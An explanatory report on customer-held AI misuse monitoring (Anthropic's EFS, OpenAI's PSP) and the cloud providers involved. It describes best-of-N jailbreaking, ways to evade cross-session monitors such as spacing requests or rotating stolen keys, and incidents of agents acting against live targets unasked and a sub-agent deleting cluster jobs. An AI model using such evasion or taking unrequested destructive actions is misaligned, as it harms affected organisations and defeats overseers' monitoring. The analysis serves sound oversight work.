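# AI safeguards inside customers' cloud accounts: how developers built them with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and the dependence they create

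## Background: who handles a request to an AI model, and who keeps a record of it

In 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI began to offer business customers a new way of monitoring their most capable models for misuse. The developer supplies monitoring software that reads logs, and the customer holds those logs in storage rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. For some customers, the cloud provider also runs the monitoring. Anthropic's system is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and OpenAI's is called Private Safety Processing (PSP). Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS in November 2026.

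### The path of one request

Suppose an analyst at a bank pastes a draft loan agreement into an internal tool and asks for a summary of the risks. The tool combines the question, the document and some standing instructions into one block of text, called the prompt. Up to this point, only the bank can read the text, store it or refuse to send it. The tool then attaches a key, a secret string that identifies the bank to the model service. Anyone who steals the key can send requests that appear to come from the bank.

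The prompt is encrypted when it leaves the bank, so a telecoms company that carries the traffic can cut the connection but cannot read the text. According to AWS's *Data protection*, connections to its services must use at least version 1.2 of TLS, the usual encryption protocol. The protection ends when a machine decrypts the connection, and that machine may belong to a company other than the one whose model the bank is paying for. OpenAI says in its data controls documentation that it uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt requests to its regional addresses in the United States and Europe. Cloudflare's systems therefore handle those prompts in readable form, at least briefly, and could in principle drop them.

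Who receives the prompt next depends on the route that the bank has bought. The September 2026 version of Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the data processor (the company that handles data on the customer's behalf) for its own programming interface, Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. These are developer-operated routes. On cloud-operated routes, the cloud provider is the processor. These include Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use models from many developers, and Google Cloud's Agent Platform. Product names can mislead, since a bank that uses Claude Platform on AWS sends its loan agreement to Anthropic rather than to AWS.

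On Bedrock, the developer gives AWS a copy of its model, and AWS installs it in an account that only its Bedrock team can access. According to AWS, the developer does not see prompts, responses or Bedrock logs. AWS's machines hold the text, but the company says its own operators have no access to it either, apart from exceptions for abuse detection.

Before the model runs, the receiving service checks the key and the customer's settings, and it can reject the request without any review of its content. If the bank has set Bedrock to store nothing and the model requires storage, Bedrock returns an error, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic's own interface does the same for Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models.

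The model then processes the prompt, which requires the text to be in the machine's memory in readable form. Encryption in transit and encryption of stored files do not protect it at this stage. The operator's internal controls determine whether an employee could access the text. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Bloomberg, November 2026), Metz reported that OpenAI had begun early tests of "private inference", which would hide prompts from the company even during processing.

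Classifiers run alongside the model. The June 2026 text of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* defines a classifier as a program that reads prompts and responses and assigns each a type of harm and a level of confidence. Anthropic builds its classifiers out of Claude models. When one detects, say, an attempt to write malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the response or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it altogether, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The cloud provider operates the EFS safeguards on Bedrock and on Google-managed deployments, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

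Either kind of operator can also block a customer entirely. Anthropic warns accounts and, in severe cases, closes them. When AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the account and may suspend access if nobody answers. A bank that doesn't check that mailbox could therefore lose access to the model even if it has broken no rules.

The response returns over the same encrypted connection, and the analyst reads it. The bank's tool can keep a copy of the whole exchange, and the operator may keep one too.

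### What the operator's record contains

An abuse monitoring log is a stored record of prompts, responses and related data, kept to detect misuse. OpenAI creates these logs by default for all use of its programming interface and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. The logs may also include results from OpenAI's classifiers.

Even within one cloud service, the amount logged varies by model. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS by default stores all traffic for up to 30 days, according to the November 2026 European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, it stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. The analyst's harmless request would probably leave no text in an abuse log if it went to an OpenAI model, but it would leave a full copy if it went to Fable 5.

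Zero data retention (ZDR) is an arrangement in which the developer keeps no prompts or responses once it has processed the request. It has exceptions, and they are easy to miss:

- Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years, even from a ZDR customer, if its automated systems flag them.
- OpenAI scans images and files on arrival. If the scan detects possible child sexual abuse material, it keeps the image for manual review whatever arrangement the customer has.
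- ZDR covers some features and leaves out others. A bank that uploads the loan agreement through Anthropic's file-storage feature has stepped outside ZDR for that file, and Anthropic confirms that nothing blocks the upload.
- To speed up repeated prompts, OpenAI may leave encrypted intermediate data on the processing machine for up to 24 hours.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of storage for its most capable models, so ordinary ZDR no longer covers them unless Anthropic expressly permits it. EFS keeps the 30-day requirement but has the customer hold the log.

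### What it means for the customer to hold the log

A customer cloud account is the part of a cloud provider's service that a customer rents and administers. The bank can create a storage bucket, which is a named container for files, in its account. When the beta opened, EFS customers could use two bucket services, Amazon S3 and Google Cloud Storage.

An access policy sets out which people and programs may do what with the bucket, or with any other resource in the account. It can also restrict the bank's own administrators. For example, AWS publishes a sample policy that bars everyone in an organisation from setting Bedrock's retention to anything but "none". An audit log records who did what and when. AWS's version, CloudTrail, records user activity and calls to AWS services. A separate abuse monitoring log holds the conversations themselves, and the audit log records who has opened them.

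Encryption at rest scrambles files on disk, so anyone who copies the disk can't read them without the key. With a customer-managed key, the bank can permit, record and revoke use of the key, though the key usually sits in the cloud provider's key service. AWS takes responsibility for the infrastructure and leaves the security settings to the customer, so the bank is at fault if its access policy lets in the wrong people.

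The phrase "our logs, our keys" may lead customers to expect more than they get. Monitoring software cannot look for misuse in encrypted text, so the customer has to let it decrypt the log. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a September 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes the claim "our employees can't see it" from "our systems can't see it". The customer's own staff may also see less than they expect. Anthropic's documentation, as reported in Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), describes safety records that can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, in a protected format that the customer's team cannot read directly. The bank still decides who may access the files and can withdraw that permission.

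### Four promises that are easy to confuse

A supplier can promise not to train on a customer's text, not to store it, not to let its employees read it, or not to analyse it by machine. Suppliers regularly make one of these promises without the others.

Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on customer text from its programming interface unless the customer opts in. By default, it still stores that text for up to 30 days. A bank that uses the service therefore still has legal exposure, because a court can demand any data a supplier holds. In 2025, in The New York Times's copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it had never stored their data.

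A company that promises not to store text can still analyze it automatically. Under zero data retention (ZDR), automated systems still evaluate each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*. The company discards the prompt after classifiers process it.

A provider can also store text without letting its staff read it. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers and move those customers to what it calls Private Retention. It then keeps the text in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and bars its staff from reading them unless the law requires it. Bedrock's settings also separate storage from review. One setting lets AWS store text for some models without reading it. A more permissive setting, which Fable 5 requires of customers without ZDR, lets AWS employees review the text. How much they may review is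 unclear. According to AWS's retention guide, they may review any request to such a model, but the European edition of its abuse-detection page limits review to flagged traffic. The difference matters greatly to a bank whose prompts include privileged legal documents, and the bank would want AWS to settle the matter in writing.

Not analysing text by machine is the one promise that neither EFS nor PSP can make, because analysis is their purpose. Ordinary cloud storage comes closest to keeping it. The DeepLearning.AI article contrasts the developers' discretion to decide what counts as unsafe with the simpler practice of large cloud companies, which it says can be expected to leave stored data alone unless they receive a warrant or court order. If that expectation is right, AWS can store a bank's loan files for years without examining them, but run every prompt that quotes those files through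 a classifier.

### What each party wants

The developer wants to catch misuse that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company's software looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. OpenAI wants to receive a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Both companies also want to sell to banks, hospitals and law firms, which gives them a reason to collect less data. In a report that Metz quotes, Anthropic conceded that its 30-day rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

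Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) suggests that large regulated companies want to keep the records themselves. They mostly accept that somebody should look for misuse, but they object to an outside reviewer and to having one more company hold their clients' data. The evidence comes from the 100 or more customers that Anthropic says it consulted. Help Net Security rightly describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers, so smaller companies may want something else, such as not having to run a storage bucket and an alert queue at all.

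The cloud provider wants to sell computing power, access to models, and storage. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the logs. That income is probably small, because Anthropic expects the fees to be "immaterial" next to what customers already pay for cloud storage. The provider has more to gain from regulated customers who would otherwise not use the newest models on its platform.

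AWS also has its own privacy commitments, and in 2026 these conflicted with a developer's demands. AWS advertises that Bedrock never shares customers' data with model developers. But InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June, customers could use it only under a setting that sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. For every earlier model, the text had stayed within AWS. By November the setting still existed in name, but AWS's documentation now states that no content goes to developers and that AWS itself carries out the human review some of them require as a condition of access. In June, AWS's general text on abuse detection had still assured customers that no human would review their prompts. AWS has given up that promise for Fable 5 customers without ZDR in order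 to restore its promise not to share their data with developers.

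## Setting the requirements: what monitoring needs and what customers would accept

AWS changed its terms to accommodate Anthropic's 30-day storage rule, which took effect on 9 June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is on general sale and has extra safeguards, mainly against cyber and biological misuse. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation.

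### From the June rule to the November beta

Anthropic had been preparing the change since at least March. According to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals and deadlines, staff sent the leadership a report on data retention on 29 March. On 5 May the company announced a major project on retention for certain future models, but set no public deadline. The change took effect five weeks later.

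For most users nothing changed. Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations, and business customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement had no settings to change. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required ZDR customers to turn on storage for each workspace where they wanted the new models. On Microsoft Foundry, they had to create a separate Azure subscription. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explained that a company with a ZDR agreement voided it for any traffic it sent to these models and could not opt out.

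Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests for AI models, also declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private test questions. In a risk report of 14 August, Anthropic admitted that the retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", Axios reported.

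OpenAI did not adopt such a rule. On 19 August it previewed PSP and promised approved business customers its most capable models with ZDR. The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that his company had been working with more than 100 customers on monitoring that would run on data in the customers' own infrastructure. The Stack took his post as confirmation of press reports about the plan. Working with that many customers takes more than a day, so OpenAI's preview cannot have prompted Anthropic's design, though it may have hastened the disclosure.

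Anthropic formally announced EFS on 1 September, together with Fable 5.1, and opened the public beta on 23 November. EFS changed where customers store the log but kept the 30-day retention requirement, as Metz reported in November. Some coverage of the September announcement mistakenly said the requirement had ended, including CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

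### Why the developers want logs at all

Anthropic and OpenAI give the same basic reason, that someone can split a harmful project into requests that each look acceptable. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation could come from a conscientious system administrator, but together they might be the early stages of an attack.

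Persistence is another pattern that doesn't show up in a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. A classifier that checks each request separately cannot count the attempts. Anthropic reported that it built an automated system to attack its own biological-weapons classifiers and compared it with entrants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. The system equalled or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifier. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Such an automated search presumably involves many related requests, which would appear together in a log.

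Stolen credentials give customers their own reason to want monitoring. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes several cases. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think-tanks for a month using only stolen keys, and mixed the attack traffic with that of the keys' rightful owners. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. These requests appeared to come from paying customers, who would have been billed for them and suspected first. Anthropic says that the attackers took the keys from customers' systems and never compromised its own.

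The third concern is agents, which are models that carry out a task through a long series of actions and sometimes do things nobody asked for. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, says that the UK AI Security Institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times in late July across several models. In ten runs, a model acted on its own against real targets on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The Institute had removed Mythos 5's normal safeguards and deliberately granted internet access, so the rate is weak evidence of what would happen in ordinary use by a bank.

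A less dramatic incident inside Anthropic is a better argument for logs. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic had neither logged nor monitored this employee's use, so staff learned of the problem from the deletion itself. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but admits it can't confirm this because no record exists. A log might not have prevented the deletion, but it would have let someone find out what happened.

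### The operation against fifty organisations

When EFS entered beta, Help Net Security illustrated the need for it with a case from the September threat report about a group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-10007. Anthropic describes the members as Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, including energy, healthcare and finance companies and several government agencies.

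The operators used Claude to organise the work as well as to do it. A lead agent split the reconnaissance and the later stages of an intrusion among many sub-agents that worked in parallel. The group saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so each session could resume where the last had stopped. Another set of agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one such effort produced more than a dozen possible findings in a month. The operators extracted student data from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's production systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in South-East Asia.

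Anthropic's argument for monitoring draws on cases like this. Legitimate researchers routinely take apart the software of security products, so a classifier that reads only one such request is unlikely to flag it. The purpose becomes much clearer when the same accounts also hold stolen passwords and a list of foreign ministries.

But Anthropic's case study does not explain how the company found the group. Anthropic mentions only that it banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity. Its investigators must have had extensive records, since they could describe thousands of tool calls and their order. This is good evidence that stored transcripts help an investigation, but weaker evidence that software reading those transcripts raised the first alarm, which is what EFS has to do.

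The 30-day rule does not apply to the models that the fifty-organisation group used. Anthropic found attackers using Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and says it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which it partly credits to their safeguards. Attackers had also had little time with Fable 5, which had been on sale for less than three months when the period covered by the threat report ended.

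Nearly everything known about these operations comes from Anthropic, which selected the cases and calls them notable rather than typical. A different case in the same report has some outside support, since Microsoft had already published an account in July of the hotel-network technique that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. The general pattern is older than the retention rule. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a Chinese state-sponsored operation from September 2025 against roughly 30 targets.

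### Whether monitoring across sessions catches more

The most direct evidence is a short claim in the August risk report. As ai.rud.is recounts it, Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. If that is accurate, checks on single requests missed real attacks. But "several" is a small, vague number, and without a total, readers cannot tell whether looking across requests adds one attack in ten to what Anthropic already catches, or one in a thousand.

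Another episode from the same risk report supports keeping transcripts, though for a different reason. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rated model responses for Anthropic worked without the classifiers that block biological misuse. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped Anthropic from recording their warnings. When the company discovered the gap, it could still check for misuse because it had kept transcripts. It ran a newer classifier over them, which flagged 62 that were not part of authorised testing, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in those.

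An incident on those same contractor platforms suggests the opposite. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including an early version of Mythos. Although Anthropic controlled the platform, it learned of the misuse from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then the contractors had had access to Mythos for roughly two weeks. Their traffic did not pass through the service that customers use, so the incident does not directly test customer monitoring.

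Storing data also achieves little if the monitoring software reads only a fraction of it. Coverage in Anthropic's internal monitoring ranged from every transcript for some common coding agents to 0.02% for miscellaneous traffic. ai.rud.is points out that the cyber incidents behind a raised risk rating all occurred in a category that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. A customer who agrees to keep everything for 30 days could reasonably ask how much of it the software will examine.

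Neither Anthropic's retention policy nor its September announcement gives a detection rate, a false alarm rate, or a comparison of the two methods on the same traffic. OpenAI's case, as Axios reported it in August, rested on Houze's hypothetical example and offered less evidence than Anthropic's. Anthropic has the stored traffic to run a useful test. It could take a large set of logs containing known attacks, run the single-request classifiers over it, then run the cross-session software with one day, one week and one month of history, and count the attacks found and false alarms raised in each run.

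Anthropic's conduct suggests that it did not consider the logs indispensable for every customer. From 1 September it allowed eligible enterprises to use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary ZDR until EFS was ready, which took nearly twelve weeks even for the first beta users. During that time Anthropic could analyse neither its own logs nor the customers' logs for this traffic, because it had neither. It may have judged, sensibly, that vetted large companies posed a modest risk for a few months, but that is hard to reconcile with its August risk report, which called retention essential. The interval also can't serve as an experiment, because without stored logs nobody can count what the classifiers missed.

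### Why thirty days

Anthropic has explained why it wants to store data for a period, but has said much less about the length of that period. Help Net Security pointed out that the September announcement refers to "a meaningful period of time" but gives no argument for 30 days. Anthropic also published a white paper on the rule, which Forrester says covers how the data is used and protected, and when Anthropic keeps it for longer.

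The available facts do not support 30 days over any other period. Douglas wrote that anomalies are much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour", which suggests a shorter period. The attacks in the threat report vary widely in length. One breach of a software company took hours from first access to bulk theft. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The ShinyHunters affiliates used their stolen key for three weeks, and the activist continued for a month.

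The longer campaigns fit a 30-day log well, but a monitor can detect a campaign without seeing all of it, and a week of logs might show enough of the pattern to tell the attacker from the rightful user. Biological misuse is a better argument for keeping a month of logs. In assessing the contractor episode, Anthropic reasoned that meaningful help towards a biological weapon would require repeated interaction over weeks. Someone working that slowly might do too little in any one week to stand out.

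A rolling 30-day log may be too short for investigations after the fact. The contractor gap lasted eleven months, and such a log would have kept only about the last month of it.

Thirty days is also the limit that OpenAI and AWS already used for their ordinary abuse monitoring logs, so Anthropic may simply have followed industry practice. The figure is a reasonable starting point, but Anthropic's announcement offers no technical study to support it. A customer who asks for 14 days, or a supervisor who thinks 30 days is excessive, would not be contradicting any published finding.

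### What customers would not accept

Large companies have long monitored their own staff for signs of theft or sabotage, and Anthropic says they wanted help extending this to AI agents. They objected to Anthropic holding and reading the data, mostly for practical reasons.

Adding a supplier that stores client data creates a lot of work. The companies told Anthropic that they must notify all their own customers of each such supplier and update their contracts. A new supplier must also meet their internal rules for storing and auditing sensitive material. The work is even greater for a company such as Snowflake, which offers AI models to its own customers and has promised them all confidentiality.

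Other rules restrict who may read the material. A law firm has to control access to privileged documents, a bank has to limit who knows about an unannounced merger, and a drug company's safety reports can contain patients' medical details. These organisations have staff who are trained and cleared to read such records, unlike reviewers at an AI company.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, allows a company to use an outside data processor under a suitable contract. CX Today's claim that storing proprietary data in this way violates GDPR and privacy frameworks is therefore too sweeping. The more mundane objections about notices, contracts and clearances are enough to explain why regulated firms stayed away.

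Anthropic had tried to limit the intrusion. Under its retention policy, no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do so. These are serious controls if they work as described, but customers still owe the notices and contracts as soon as Anthropic holds the data. Customers also had to trust Anthropic's judgement about what to flag, since the company had not disclosed its criteria.

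Anthropic was under considerable commercial pressure. It earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. It completed that sale, the largest in history, days before the beta opened. OpenAI offered ZDR on its most capable models, so a bank that disliked Anthropic's rule could use OpenAI instead.

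### How the requirements became a design

Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative. The participants included every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important and a quarter of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest US companies by revenue. Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa also took part.

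The most specific account of the work concerns the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Eight of its members spent months on the problem with Anthropic. Scott DePasquale, its president, said they had to settle who holds the data, who holds the keys, what the automated review can see, and when, if ever, a human may look. EFS is less complete on what the automated review can see than on the other three questions.

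| What customers asked for | What EFS offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Custody: no additional supplier to hold client data | The log stays in the customer's own cloud account | The November beta supported Amazon and Google storage, but not yet Azure |
| Keys: control over encryption | Customers can choose to manage the keys themselves | The monitoring software must still decrypt the log to read it |
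| Reviewer: their own cleared staff | Alerts go to the customer, and Anthropic's staff do not review the content | The customer has to find people to handle the alerts |
| Automated review that meets regulators' standards | The customer controls how people review what the software finds | Anthropic had not disclosed its detection criteria when it announced EFS |

Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, was satisfied that the bank would keep control of its logs and keys. He said in a statement reproduced by Help Net Security that "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys". Anthropic had collected his statement for its launch, along with others from customers who had helped with the design. The statements are good evidence of what those customers wanted. Most customers had not yet used the monitoring, so the statements do little to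 show that it works.

In return, Anthropic gave up something substantial, because its threat intelligence team cannot read the customer's log under EFS. People on that team investigated the cases that the company uses to justify retention, and they evidently had detailed transcripts. With EFS, Anthropic is relying on software to find the pattern and on the customer's staff to recognise what it means. The company was removing its own reviewers from these logs before it had finished the system that might replace them. In October 2026, it still listed fully automated attack investigations as a goal for January 2027, and planned to begin with cyber attacks on only some of its products.

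Moving the logs into customers' custody may also make some attacks harder to detect. The activist in the threat report rotated among keys stolen from different owners. If the software examines each customer's log separately, each log would show only part of such a campaign. Anthropic says that effective detection requires correlation "across time and accounts", but its September announcement does not specify whether EFS can link activity across unrelated companies' accounts. A security team should ask, because the answer determines how much protection it gains against attacks that began in another company's account.

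### What the cloud providers contributed

Anthropic says it developed EFS in close collaboration with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. It does not say which company designed which part, or whether any of the cloud providers influenced the requirements. The announcement names the three as partners and lists their storage services, but the requests it describes in detail came from customers.

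More is known about how AWS and Google help run the safeguards. Under Anthropic's retention policy, each company holds the stored data on its own cloud-operated route and runs the EFS safeguards there. This is a larger role than Sharma described in September, when he said Anthropic would operate the detection. Microsoft's contribution is the hardest to identify. Anthropic named it as a partner and promised support for Azure storage, but Microsoft Foundry was still "coming soon" when the beta opened.

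### Who was not in the room

Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that startups and law firms took part in the consultation alongside investment banks and large technology companies. But most of the participants Anthropic has named are large enterprises with security departments and existing cloud accounts, and the design assumes that a customer has both. OpenAI described its August testers only as early customers, so outsiders know even less about whose needs shaped PSP.

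Smaller buyers may have wanted different terms, such as a shorter storage period or an independent reviewer shared by several firms. They did not get the terms the banks negotiated either. According to PYMNTS, the June rule still applies to subscribers who use these models without an enterprise plan. A three-person law firm without an enterprise plan has the same duty of confidentiality as a global firm, but Anthropic still holds the small firm's prompts for 30 days.

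## Setting up Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Companies must apply for EFS through a form on Anthropic's sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, where Anthropic warns that completing the form does not guarantee access. Eligibility depends on the organisation's existing agreements with Anthropic, according to Exame, so the first step is to contact the account manager. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested the system privately before the beta. Anthropic may still change how it works.

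On Bedrock, AWS gives customers who are eligible for EFS ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 as a stopgap until 31 December 2026. After that, its usual 30-day storage and possible staff review will apply. AWS still described customer-owned buckets as a plan in early November, but the beta has since opened on Bedrock. An eligible customer that wants to avoid AWS's own logs should therefore finish setting up EFS before the new year.

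### What the system covers

In September Anthropic promised EFS for all its main business products. Help Net Security lists four routes for the November beta: Claude Platform (Anthropic's own service for developers), Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Claude on Google Cloud. The list omits Claude Enterprise, the plan through which office staff use the chat application. Anthropic stores those chats under its standard retention terms, so a bank could set up EFS for its internal tools while Anthropic still stores its employees' chats.

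Whether zero data retention (ZDR) applies to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, depends on how developers sign in. If they use a key from a Claude Platform workspace, the tool follows that workspace's data settings. If they sign in through Claude Enterprise, Anthropic has to switch on ZDR separately, according to its *Zero data retention*.

Coverage also has limits within Claude Platform. It applies to requests sent through the Messages API, the standard interface for submitting a prompt and receiving a response, in an environment configured for EFS. As Exame reports from Anthropic's documentation, it does not automatically extend to three other features, each with its own storage rules in Anthropic's retention guide:

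- Anthropic keeps files uploaded through the Files API until someone deletes them or they expire.
- It keeps the results of batch jobs, which process many requests together, for 29 days.
- It keeps transcripts from Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents, until the customer deletes them.

EFS excludes Managed Agents, even though misbehaving agents are one of the main reasons for monitoring. Anthropic can presumably still check those agents' transcripts under its ordinary terms, but the customer does not hold them. A team that wants its agents under EFS would have to run them itself and send each step through the Messages API.

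### The bucket, the key and the permission

The customer starts by creating a bucket, setting its access policy and turning on audit logging. Files must stay in the bucket for at least 30 days, and the customer has to decide when they expire after that. Without an expiry rule, the bucket could accumulate years of confidential prompts, and a court could demand all of them.

The customer can next create an encryption key in its cloud provider's key service and set the bucket to use it. Anthropic also has a separate feature, described in its *Customer-managed encryption keys*, that uses a customer's key from AWS, Google Cloud or Azure to encrypt data that Anthropic stores. According to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, the cloud provider makes an entry in the customer's audit log each time Anthropic uses the key.

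Once a customer attaches a key to Anthropic's service, it can never detach the key or substitute a different one. It can only rotate the key, which means replacing the secret material inside it. The key protects only data written after it takes effect. On Claude Platform, a workspace with a key must also retain data, which seems to conflict with the zero retention advertised for EFS. Anthropic may count the customer's bucket as retention, or the key may be meant for customers who leave their logs with Anthropic. Because attaching a key is irreversible, a security team should resolve this question first.

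For customers who gained access through EFS, attaching the first key on Claude Platform also turns on Access Transparency, which provides audit logs of access to their data. Organisations with Access Transparency cannot call the Claude API directly from a web browser, so a trial in one workspace could break a browser-based application elsewhere in the company. Companies that already had ZDR will have dealt with this, because Anthropic blocks their browser calls too.

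The last step is to give the service permission to write new records to the bucket, and the monitoring software permission to read them and decrypt them with the key. The monitoring software's permission goes to the cloud provider on cloud-operated routes and presumably to Anthropic on developer-operated ones. Jon Turow of Anthropic described the software to Metz as Anthropic software run by the cloud service, which fits the cloud-operated routes better than the others.

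### From a request to a Safety Case

After set-up, a request to Fable 5.1 reaches the model as before. The classifiers that check single requests still run, and Anthropic's usage policies still apply. The service then copies the prompt and the response to the customer's bucket and deletes its temporary copy. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, says this deletion happens promptly but doesn't specify how soon. Anthropic says that neither it nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

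However, the two-year exception for flagged text may still apply. It was still in Anthropic's retention guide on 10 November, about two weeks before the beta opened. If it applies under EFS, Anthropic could hold copies of the conversations a customer most wants to keep private. The customer should ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that flagged text also stays in the customer's bucket.

The monitoring software periodically scans the log for patterns across requests. Turow told Metz that it runs "occasional 15-minute scans", which may mean scans that last 15 minutes or scans that run every 15 minutes. The difference matters to a company whose key has been stolen, because software that scans every 15 minutes could examine new traffic within minutes, while occasional scans could come after a delay of any length.

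It is also unclear how far back each scan looks. In September Anthropic described a "rolling window of traffic" without giving its length. Help Net Security pointed out that the length affects what an attacker could hide by spacing requests apart. Customers must store 30 days of data, but the software may not consider all 30 days at once. If it compared only the last 24 hours of traffic, an attacker who sent one request every two days could escape detection.

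When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi, this short record gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses. The customer can collect it from cloud storage or through an API and feed it into the system where its security team already receives other alerts.

A team that opens a Safety Case therefore learns, for example, that transcripts 4,071 and 4,388 may show an attempt to develop a cyber weapon. Someone has to read them to judge whether they do. Abdullahi writes that the security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, but that is hard if, as Exame reported, the staff cannot read the log directly.

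The two descriptions are compatible if Anthropic provides a tool that opens flagged transcripts, or if customers are meant to look up the identifiers in their own records. Until Anthropic clarifies this, it is safest for the customer's application to keep its own readable copy of each exchange, along with the identifier that Claude returned. The security team can then read flagged exchanges, but the copies form a second sensitive archive that the customer must protect.

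The protected format also shows that "our keys" may mean little in practice. If the customer's key were the only protection, an administrator with permission to use it could read the log. There is probably a second layer that the customer cannot remove. Anthropic may want one because the records can include the model's reasoning, which AI developers are often reluctant to expose in full. With this second layer, the customer could use its key to block all access to the log but could not use it to read the log.

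### Who can see what

The table below shows the access Anthropic has described, including in statements to the press. It covers customers who use their own storage and fully automated review.

| Party | Prompts and responses | Alerts and related data |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's staff | Can read copies kept by their own applications, but cannot directly read the protected log | Can read the Safety Case |
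| Anthropic's staff | Cannot read the stored text | Receive an alert and monitoring metadata |
| Monitoring software | Reads the decrypted log | Creates the Safety Case |
| Cloud provider's staff | Cannot read the stored text | Access not specified |
| Cloud provider's systems | Store the log, and also run the model and the monitoring on cloud-operated routes | Store the Safety Case if the customer collects it from a bucket |

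In its September announcement, Anthropic wrote that flags "go directly to the customer and their people take it from there", which many readers would have taken to mean that Anthropic receives nothing. In November Turow said that Anthropic also gets an alert, though it cannot open the related data. The September statement left out this alert, which customers with privileged or secret information would want to know about, but it was not strictly false, since a flag can go directly to two places.

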